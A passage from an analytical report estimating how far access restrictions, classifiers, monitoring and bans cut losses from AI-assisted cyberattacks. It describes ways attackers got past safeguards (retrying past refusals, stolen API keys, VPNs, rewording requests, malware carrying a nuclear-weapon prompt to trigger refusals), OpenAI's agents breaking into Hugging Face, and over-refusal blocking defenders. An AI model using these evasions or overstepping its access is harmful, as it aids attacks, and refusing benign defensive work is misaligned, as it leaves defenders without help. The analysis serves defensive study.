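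AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because there are few of them. A model with enough hacking skill can also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so they are probably slightly more capable than the results suggest. The gap seems to be shrinking, because AISI measured six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. An earlier AISI report, using data from outside the institute, puts the gap in general AI abilities at four to eight months.

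The estimate is based on what open-weight models had already matched. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict when they will match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances. A later test of Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 shows that this may take longer in some areas than in others. AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights at the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced. An open-weight model released that soon could be well behind Mythos Preview even if the usual lag still holds.

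Neither cost nor safeguards would deter many attackers from switching to other models. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without refusing.

### A limit on the first year's benefit

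The lag gives a simple limit on what an access restriction can achieve. Suppose a substitute gives attackers no uplift until it catches up with the restricted model, *L* months after that model appears, and full uplift from then on. For a lag of up to 12 months, its average uplift in the first year is:

(12 − *L*) ÷ 12 = 1 − *L*/12

If nobody gets past the vetting, restricting access prevents 33% of the AI-added loss over one year when attackers can use a substitute model after four months, and 58% when they can use one after seven. Over two years, these shares fall to 17% and 29%, because the substitute is available for a larger part of the period.

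In practice, substitution is more gradual. Attackers already had older models when Mythos Preview appeared, and a model that is several months behind still gives some uplift. If the substitute gives a share *p* of the full uplift before it catches up, the restriction prevents only (1 − *p*) × *L*/12 of the AI-added loss in the first year. The table shows this result for invented values of *p*.

| Lag | No earlier uplift | 20% of full uplift earlier | 50% of full uplift earlier |
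|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| 4 months | 33% | 27% | 17% |
| 6 months | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 7 months | 58% | 47% | 29% |

Other delays make restrictions more effective than the table suggests. Groups have to hear about the new model, find computers that can run it and adapt their tools to it. If they took two months to switch and got no uplift in the meantime, a four-month lag would become six. A substitute may also catch up at different times for different kinds of work, as GLM-5.2 did on short tasks and on the ranges, so a group that needs a new browser exploit may have to wait longer than one that mostly writes ordinary malware.

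The table includes a one-month row because the closest substitute may be another closed model. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and did equally well when AISI first tested the two on The Last Ones. If attackers could evade GPT-5.5's safeguards, withholding Mythos Preview delayed them by a few weeks at most. One developer's restriction therefore reduces risk much more if its competitors protect similar models equally well.

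Developers also keep releasing better models, so by the time open-weight models match one restricted model, a better restricted model may be available. AISI estimates that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the best can handle tasks about 55% as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. This suggests that restrictions keep some value for as long as open-weight models lag. But the difference in losses could be much smaller than the difference in task length, since either model would be enough to breach many poorly defended firms.

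### Is the delay worth having?

One view is that restricting access to a model is futile once open-weight models match it, because vetting users would then stop few attackers while still turning away some legitimate defenders. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after others have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

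The opposing view is that even a short delay is valuable because defenders can use it to fix software. The programmer Simon Willison supported the limited release on these grounds in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), citing Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

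The two views differ mainly on how much defenders fix before the substitute arrives. If fixes made during the delay prevent a share *f* of the AI-added loss afterwards, the restriction prevents this share in the first year, ignoring any earlier uplift from substitutes:

*L*/12 + *f* × (1 − *L*/12)

With a lag of six months, the restriction prevents 50% if *f* is zero, 55% if *f* is 10% and 75% if *f* is 50%. Over two years, the same three cases give 25%, 33% and 63%. The fixes matter more over the longer period because a flaw that defenders fixed during the delay stays fixed.

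### What did defenders fix during the head start?

Some large software makers used the time well. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in about a month. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with over five times the usual number of patches. But for most partners, Anthropic has published only the number of flaws found. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

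More data are available for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. It reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain each project and publishes a running count. The table compares the count on 22 May, recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with the one Anthropic (2026) gave on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
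|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, Mythos Preview had been out for nearly seven months, the upper end of AISI's estimated lag. About seven-eighths of the reported flaws still had no known patch. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Its models had also flagged 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked.

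Human labor limits how quickly flaws get fixed, because someone has to confirm each one, write a report, and design and test a fix. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By contrast, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, so these fixes did not depend on access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since promised $35m in credits for patching and related work on open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

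Some of the unpatched reports will be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers without an independent check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Patched flaws can still be dangerous, because a published patch protects only the users who install it and can show attackers where the flaw was.

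*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, is more critical and counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September. That count comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, while the 629 comes from Anthropic's summary count. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates the list only occasionally and in bulk, which may explain part of the difference. Even the higher figure is about 1.7% of all the possible flaws.

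VulnCheck also found around 1,650 entries marked as duplicates, up from two in September, and thinks other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. It notes that in one case the security firm AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Some of the patches would therefore have appeared without Mythos Preview, so *f* should count only the extra or earlier ones. If defenders can find these flaws with other tools, attackers may be able to as well.

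Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could also mean that patches arrived in time, or that nobody has noticed the attacks yet.

None of these figures measures *f* directly. The 12% of reported open-source flaws with known patches is probably too high an estimate of *f* for the criminal groups in the example, because many of their attacks would rely on stolen passwords, deceived employees or old flaws that firms never patched. *f* could be much higher for software whose makers fix flaws quickly and install updates automatically, such as browsers.

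### The value used in the running example

For the running example, suppose that the lag is six months and that substitutes give 20% of the full uplift before they catch up. Both values are invented, although the lag lies within AISI's range. Attackers who lose access then recover 60% of the AI-added loss by switching models, and the restriction prevents 40%. If the restriction were the only safeguard, the expected loss in the first year would be:

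$100m baseline + 60% × $100m = $160m

This assumes that no group gets in through a stolen account or an insider, and it leaves out the benefit of fixing flaws during the delay. Classifiers also prevent less loss when attackers can switch models. If all the attackers who gave up on the protected model switched to another and recovered 60% of what they had lost, the classifiers would prevent only 28% of the AI-added loss instead of 70%.

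The 40% figure depends heavily on how long a rival's model takes to catch up. If one caught up after a month and attackers could easily evade its safeguards, the restriction would prevent about 7% of the losses added by AI.

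## How much harm do monitoring and account bans prevent?

Some attackers will get past classifiers and access restrictions. A developer can still detect them by monitoring how an account behaves over many requests, and then ban the account. By then the attacker has usually received some help, so the harm a ban prevents depends largely on whether it comes before the attack is finished.

### From a flag to a ban

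Monitoring starts with automated tools that flag suspicious use. The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds. A developer can have a second language model judge each exchange, but this uses more computing power as traffic grows. Linear probes, simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal calculations, use much less computing power. Developers can also keep logs and search them later for patterns that the real-time tools missed. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also gets leads from its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

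The response usually becomes stricter as the evidence builds up. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues first suspends an account that keeps making suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. OpenAI also uses a milder measure than a ban, training its model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

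Each step affects a different part of the risk calculation.

| Step | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Flag and human review | Nothing directly, but slow review delays all the later steps |
| Suspension or ban | The number of AI-assisted attempts, and the chance of success of an attack already under way |
| Warning to the victim | The chance of success if the intruder has not finished, otherwise the size of the loss |
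| Report to authorities | The number of future attempts, if it leads to arrests or the seizure of servers |

A ban cuts off further help, but the attacker keeps any code the model has already written and can still use it if it works. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts the company banned for developing malware, including password stealers and a program for controlling other people's computers.

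Warning a victim can prevent losses that banning the attacker's account can't, because a firm that knows about an intruder can change its passwords and disconnect the affected machines even if the attacker no longer needs AI. A warning might also stop an attack that would have succeeded without AI, so warnings are a partial exception to the rule that safeguards can reduce only the harm AI adds. Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and other companies about the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, but its description of the case does not show how much loss this prevented.

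### Interruption and deterrence

A ban interrupts an attack that has already begun. The prospect of a ban or an arrest might also deter people from trying, which would lower the probability of action in FAIR. The two effects need separate evidence. Developers can count the accounts they ban, but they have no record of the people who decide against misusing a model.

The developers' case reports document interruption but don't measure deterrence. Clymer and colleagues model one form of deterrence, in which some attackers give up because bans make an attack take too long, but their model relies only on expert estimates.

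The attackers in the case reports took precautions against detection instead of giving up. The French-speaking hacktivist, for example, rotated between stolen API keys to blend in with the traffic of the keys' owners. This suggests that the risk of detection creates some extra work for attackers, since stealing keys takes effort. But the reports cover only attackers who were caught, so we can't tell from them how many others were deterred.

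### How detection time limits the benefit

A simple model of interruption assumes that the developer has the same chance of detecting a campaign on every day it continues. If the daily rate is *r*, the share of campaigns that the developer stops before they finish, after *t* days, is:

share stopped = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

If the rate were 3.6% a day (an invented figure), the average time to detection would be about 28 days. The table uses this rate to show how the benefit depends on the campaign's length. Its third column adds a one-day delay between the first flag and the ban. The fourth has no delay but assumes that the harm builds up evenly over the campaign instead of all coming at the end.

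| Length of campaign | Share stopped | Share stopped with a one-day delay | Share of harm prevented if it builds up evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 2 days | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 days | 30% | 28% | 16% |
| 30 days | 66% | 65% | 39% |

Monitoring is therefore much less effective against faster attacks. A group that uses AI to shorten a campaign from ten days to two cuts its risk of being stopped from 30% to 7%. The delay for review halves the protection against two-day campaigns but hardly matters for long ones.

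Real attacks can be even faster. Anthropic reports breaches that took two to three hours, and one attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' cloud systems in about 34 hours. To stop 30% of three-hour attacks, a developer would need to detect attacks in about eight hours on average, including review.

When an attacker has many victims, the harm a ban prevents depends on how early it comes. If a criminal robs one firm a day for ten days and the developer bans the account on the sixth day, the ban doesn't help the first five firms. A ban prevents more when most of the harm comes at the end of an attack, as when an attacker has to steal data before demanding a ransom.

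One reason the model may be too pessimistic about fast attacks is that a three-hour break-in may follow days of scanning and malware development, during which the AI developer could have noticed the attacker. The model should count the time available for detection from the first detectable misuse. This change adds less time for a group that reuses its tools, since its later attacks need less preparation.

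Second, a faster attacker sends more requests per day and may be easier to notice. If detection depends on the number of requests, sending the same requests in two days raises the daily detection rate to 18%, and the developer still detects 30% of campaigns. The number it stops in time then depends on the speed of review.

### Why most alerts are false

Review takes time because nearly all users are harmless. In a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of a million requests are malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would have to find 95 malicious requests among about 10,100 flagged ones.

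- True alerts: 95% × 100 = 95
- False alerts: 1% × 999,900 = 9,999

Although the detector sounds very accurate, fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts is correct. If a person spent five minutes on each alert, checking them all would take about 840 hours. Automatically banning the account behind every alert would avoid this delay, but about 105 harmless requests would trigger a ban for each malicious one that did.

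A second detector can reduce the number of alerts. If it caught 90% of the malicious requests that reached it, wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones and made its errors independently of the first, about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. The two detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because a harmless request that looks malicious enough to trigger one will often trigger the other.

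Judging whole accounts helps for a similar reason. If errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 50 requests has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a one in 7,000 chance of five or more. An attacker may trigger dozens of flags. This calculation doesn't hold for professional security testers, whose ordinary work can trigger flags repeatedly.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that users who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, could regain it through the company's vetting programme. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. This should inconvenience fewer legitimate users, but checking each request separately would miss an attack divided into harmless-looking steps.

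The Frontier Model Forum describes the same tradeoff between catching more misuse and raising fewer false alarms. It considers human reviewers better at judging ambiguous cases, at least for now, but slow and hard to add in large enough numbers. Bans that wait for their review can therefore come too late, even if the detector is excellent.

### What developers disclose about detection times

To estimate the daily rate, an analyst needs to know when each campaign began misusing the model and when the developer stopped it. Published cases rarely give both dates. Anthropic says it detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, but without a starting date, an analyst can't calculate how long detection took.

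Some cases instead show how long misuse lasted. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks, and the hacktivist campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. At a detection rate of 3.6% a day, about half of all campaigns would go undetected for three weeks and about a third for a month. Both cases are compatible with that rate, but also with much lower ones.

Influence campaigns may go unnoticed for longer. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to news outlets. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that outlets had published between July 2025 and October 2026. If the operation used ChatGPT from the start, it lasted about 15 months, which would be almost impossible if the chance of detection were 3.6% a day. But editing an article looks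 much less suspicious than scanning a company's network, so the case is weak evidence of how long cyberattacks go undetected.

Published durations are also biased downwards because they cover only detected campaigns, and undetected ones may have lasted the longest.

Attackers can do a lot of harm before they are banned. By the time Anthropic disrupted the hacktivist campaign, the attacker had copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The benefit of the ban is the harm it prevented after that point, but Anthropic does not estimate what the attacker would have taken next.

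### Returning users and identity checks

A banned attacker can open or steal another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after OpenAI had banned it. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI found that operators in China had used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around its ban on access from China. The same methods would work for hackers, though neither case involved hacking.

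How quickly attackers return can matter as much as how quickly the developer detects them. In the running example, whose figures are invented, each group makes 25 attempts a year with unrestricted AI and spends ten working days on each. At a detection rate of 3.6% per working day, a group that always returns would average 0.36 bans per attempt. If it replaced its account in one working day and resumed where it left off, each attempt would take 10.36 working days. The group would make 24.1 attempts a year, and the total loss would fall from $200m to $193m. Bans would prevent only 7% of the AI-added loss. If replacing an account took five working days, bans would prevent about 30%.

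Identity checks are meant to slow down the replacement of banned accounts. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the delay with a separate red team that tries to get new accounts despite the checks. Since the red team can't legally buy stolen identities, experts have to estimate how much faster a criminal would be.

Criminals already have ways around identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that automated sign-ups to financial exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity verification. The group also sent victims to imitation verification sites, where they completed a genuine identity check while the group captured their documents and the verified session. These methods targeted other companies' services, so they don't show how well an AI developer's checks would work.

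An attacker who uses a stolen API key avoids the identity check, because the key's owner has already passed it. Anthropic reports that fraudulent resellers switch to new stolen keys as old ones stop working, so a ban may barely disrupt an attacker who buys from them. Unless the developer also tells the key's owner about the theft, the thief may steal the replacement key.

### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

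Some monitoring depends on stored requests. A developer that agrees not to keep a customer's data can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't search past requests when they learn about a new kind of attack. They would also find it harder to connect steps that an attacker spread over several weeks.

There are good reasons for such agreements. The Frontier Model Forum notes that extensive logging raises privacy concerns, and that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate for users who handle classified information. In those cases, it suggests relying more on controlling who gets access. Access controls work less well if an attacker steals the customer's key.

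As a hypothetical example, suppose a fifth of AI-assisted attacks go through accounts whose data the provider doesn't store, and monitoring stops none of these attacks but 30% of the rest. Monitoring would then stop 24% of attacks overall. That share would fall further if attackers learned which customers had no-storage agreements and looked for their API keys.

### Why the number of bans does not measure success

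Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the second half of 2025. It reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025).

These totals cover every kind of violation. Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts in unsupported countries or breaking its terms of service, so the increase may be unrelated to hacking. Users appealed against 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000, or 11% of the appealed bans and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage measures the share of bans that were wrong, because some wrongly banned users never appeal.

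Even an exact count of bans for cyber misuse would not show what share of attackers a developer catches. A developer that bans 1,000 attackers may have caught half of 2,000 or 1% of 100,000. The count could also rise because detection improved, as with the 832 banned accounts, or because the same people opened more accounts.

A developer could let an independent team open test accounts and run simulated attacks against practice networks, without telling the staff who review alerts. Because the team would know the total number of campaigns, including any the developer missed, it could calculate what share the developer stopped and how long that took.

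For example, suppose the team runs 50 ten-day campaigns and the developer stops 15, or 30%. If the accounts were active for 420 days in total, the daily rate would be 15 ÷ 420, or about 3.6%. With only 50 campaigns, the true share stopped could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. If the developer stopped the same share of 500 campaigns, the range would narrow to about 26% to 34%.

The result would apply to real attackers only if the test accounts behaved like theirs. Some accounts should be new, others should have a long harmless history, and a few should use a cooperating customer's key to imitate a stolen one. The team should also open new accounts after each ban and record how long that takes. The test would still miss methods the team hadn't thought of, and it could not measure deterrence.

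Developers can also test their safeguards against past incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded from "retrospective testing" that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. This is weaker evidence than a blind test, because the company already knew what it was looking for. The incident also involved a model acting on its own, so the test can't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a criminal customer.

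A developer could also estimate the share of operations it catches by recording whether its own tools had already flagged each one that outsiders reported. Anthropic, for example, first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group. The estimate would probably be too high, because outsiders, like the developer's tools, tend to find the most conspicuous operations.

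### The value used in the running example

For the running example, suppose that monitoring and bans prevent 30% of the AI-added loss. This figure is invented, like the others. It follows from a 3.6% chance of detection per working day and ten working days per attempt. A group that loses its account finishes the attempt as it would have without AI and gets access again only for the next attempt. If monitoring were the only safeguard, the expected loss would be:

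$100m baseline + 70% × $100m = $170m a year

This estimate depends on the assumption that banned groups carry on without AI. If every interrupted attempt failed completely, perhaps because the developer also warned the victim in time, the full $200m loss would fall by 30%, to $140m. If AI shortened each attempt to two days and the daily detection rate stayed the same, monitoring would prevent only about 7% of the AI-added loss.

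## How far do safeguards also hinder defenders?

Network defenders often need the same help as attackers. An analyst who wants to stop a piece of malware has to ask how it hides and spreads, and so does a criminal who wants to improve it. A classifier usually can't distinguish the two from the request alone, because they differ in who they are and whether they have permission. Making the classifier stricter to catch more attackers will therefore normally block more defenders too.

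In the risk calculation, lost defensive work mainly raises vulnerability. If defenders fix software flaws later, attackers get in more often, and if defenders read alerts more slowly, more intruders finish before anyone intervenes. Slower clean-up can also increase loss magnitude. Attackers who use no AI benefit too, so a safeguard that hinders defenders can raise the baseline risk, which is an invented $100m a year in the running example.

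### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic trains Claude Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four kinds of cyber request, which it describes in its account of the model's safeguards.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
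| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Patching known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

Only blocks in the last row clearly count as errors. But penetration testers do the kind of work in the second row, and Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the first. A false-positive rate that counts only errors therefore understates how much safeguards hinder defenders, because it omits legitimate work that the developer blocks on purpose.

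Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that flags routine coding and debugging more often, according to its announcement of the model's return. In the Amazon case, the extra blocking may have made little difference to attackers or defenders, because Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable 5 blocks, could find the same flaws. Blocking hinders defenders most on tasks where Fable 5 is much better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 could also help attackers most on those tasks.

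The wording of a request can decide whether a model refuses it. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) describes a report on the bypass. In the report's tests, Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed the report and saw this as the model working as intended for defence. She said Anthropic was not paying her.

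Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. By contrast, its tests found that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 and resists an automated attacker about as well. Better classifiers can therefore hinder defenders less without giving attackers noticeably more help. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5 does.

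### Complaints and refusal rates

Security researchers began complaining about Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. Franceschi-Bicchierai covered the complaints for TechCrunch in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. A Ukrainian version of the article, Сизов (2026), *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team as saying that the model refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model.

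These complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people whose requests go through rarely post about it. Palmiotti's employer also sells security services. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the safeguards overly broad.

Tests have found refusal rates from zero to nearly 100%, depending largely on what the testers asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, provides the figures for Vals AI, a company that tests models. The smallest test appears in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by the pseudonymous author seconds0. The largest appears in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI data company Scale AI.

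| Tester | Model | Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Three models from 2024 | 2,390 from a cyber defence contest | 12% |
| Vals AI | Claude Fable 5 | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| seconds0 | Claude Fable 5 | 15 textbook computer-security questions | 0% |

The Vals AI figure may include tasks that Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false-refusal rate. The seconds0 test used only 15 textbook questions, so its result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 18%, and textbook questions are unlike most security work. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed only about 8% of its general tasks to Opus 4.8, but an average over all kinds of work is even less informative for defenders.

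Campbell and colleagues studied how models responded to real requests from students who were defending live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 44% of requests about hardening systems, 34% about analysing malware and 19% about responding to incidents, but none about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. These rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, so most refusals must have had other causes.

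The models refused students more often when they said they had permission (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements and asked again, the rate fell to 13.7%. There is some reason to distrust such statements, since both GTG-1002 and the criminal behind the 2025 extortion campaign falsely claimed to be doing authorised security work. A human defender can learn to leave the statement out, but a defensive agent may have it in its standing instructions and be unable to rephrase. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent might fail without anyone noticing.

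The 12% is uncertain because a program identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, it counted half as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%, so Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds. But the program also missed some refusals. The published figures imply that about 35% of the answers it flagged in the sample were not refusals, while about 5% of those it did not flag were. In the full data, it flagged far fewer answers than it left unflagged, so if the same error rates held there, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out.

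A more serious limitation is that a refusal rate doesn't measure lost time or unpatched flaws. The study describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its contest score, which would come closer to measuring the effect on defence, but doesn't report the result.

### The "safety penalty" during an attack

The best-documented case of safeguards hindering defenders comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the company tried to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days.

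Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, also from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the refusals were errors by Anthropic's own standards, because the company classifies log analysis and incident response as benign.

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the case to argue that safeguards put defenders at a growing disadvantage. He writes for Cisco Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells security products. The "safety penalty" is the work that analysts have to do by hand when a model refuses, at a time when a delay would do the most harm. He says attackers face no such penalty. That is true of those who run unrestricted open-weight models, but attackers who use protected models have to spend time evading the safeguards.

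Bianco also says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. That is plausible, but the company does not say how long any delay lasted. Its comparison of hours with days shows how much time AI saved, whereas the delay caused by the refusals would be the difference between the actual response time and the response time with a commercial model that did not refuse.

Open-weight models reduce both how much safeguards hinder defenders and how much benefit they bring, because people who are blocked can use an open-weight model instead. Bianco objects that most organisations couldn't switch during an emergency as Hugging Face did, because they lack its experience of hosting models. This seems right, particularly for small firms. Hugging Face recommends preparing a model before an incident, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data in-house. It says its experience is not an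 argument against safeguards.

### Malware written to trigger a refusal

Attackers can also try to use safeguards against defenders. In August 2026, the security company ESET described a script that a Russia-aligned group, UAC-0099, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded malware and contained a comment asking for help making a nuclear weapon. The comment had no function in the program. ESET thinks the group hoped that an AI tool would refuse to continue because of the request and never reach the malicious code.

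ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* explains the intended effect but gives no example of a tool that the comment stopped. ESET found the script, so the comment did not hide it from everyone. The case is good evidence that attackers are trying to exploit refusals, but it does not include a success rate that a risk estimate could use.

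Looser cyber classifiers would not necessarily help here, because the comment is about nuclear weapons. The design of the analysis tool matters more. A tool that treats a refusal as "nothing found" would let the malware through, while one that sends every refused file to a person would make the comment draw attention to the malware. ESET recommends combining AI with other kinds of detection. It sells such products, but the advice doesn't depend on GuardBreaker having worked.

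### Who is left out of vetted access?

AI developers reply that defenders can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak both accept individuals, so volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply. But those who work under a pseudonym may not want to send a company their government ID, and OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key. Anthropic's Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and suggest patches, is available only to customers with an Enterprise plan.

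Small firms may have no security specialist who knows that these programmes exist. A firm that applies only after discovering an intruder could also be too late, since Anthropic aims to decide on basic access within two days, which is far longer than a three-hour attack. Independent penetration testers can't apply as individuals for the Anthropic tier that permits exploit writing. Many programmers who fix security flaws would not think of themselves as security professionals.

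Governments can also affect access. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company restored it first to a set of US organisations, while defenders abroad had to wait for further approval.

An average over all defenders would hide the differences among them. The firms least likely to get vetted access may also be the easiest to break into, and a delay by one volunteer maintainer can expose everyone who uses that maintainer's software.

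### What to measure before subtracting the cost

For repairs to software flaws, the cost to defenders can be estimated as a proportional rise in vulnerability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards block AI help with 10% of all repairs. Defenders complete half of those by other means without delay, and the other half take 60 days longer than the usual 30. The average repair time rises from 30 days to 33, or by 10%. If 40% of successful attacks exploit flaws that are awaiting repair, and attackers strike at a steady rate while a flaw is open, vulnerability rises by 4%:

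10% × 50% × (60 ÷ 30) × 40% = 4%

The comparison here is between defenders who face safeguards and the same defenders using unrestricted AI. In the running example, classifiers alone reduced the expected loss from $200m to $130m a year. If hindering defenders makes them 4% more vulnerable, the loss rises by $5.2m to about $135m, and the classifiers save about $65m instead of $70m. Of the extra $5.2m, $4m is an increase in the baseline loss.

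Hindering defenders by the same amount matters much more when safeguards do little to stop attackers. If each criminal group needs a new jailbreak only once a year, the classifiers prevent $8m of the $200m loss. A 4% rise in vulnerability would add $7.7m to the remaining $192m and cancel nearly all of the benefit.

To replace these invented numbers, researchers would need three measurements:

- **Defensive tasks blocked.** Researchers should count whole tasks, since one repair may take dozens of requests, and include authorised work that the developer blocks on purpose. Logs alone would miss defenders who have stopped asking.
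- **Share completed by other means.** After a block, researchers should record whether the defender rephrased the request, used a weaker model, switched to another developer, did the work by hand or gave up. If defenders completed 90% of blocked repairs without delay, instead of 50%, the rise in vulnerability would be only 0.8%.
- **Delay in repair.** The clock should run until users install the fix, not only until the developer publishes it. A short delay can matter a great deal. If attackers need 10 days to exploit a flaw and a firm takes 20 days to repair it, a five-day delay increases the exposed period by half.

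Anthropic could measure the combined effect in a randomised trial, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. It could put eligible defenders on a waiting list for Mythos 5.1, choose at random who gets access first, and compare how quickly the two groups repair similar flaws. The trial would need to include small firms and volunteer maintainers, since large security teams can more easily work around a refusal.

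## How can the separate effects be combined and checked?

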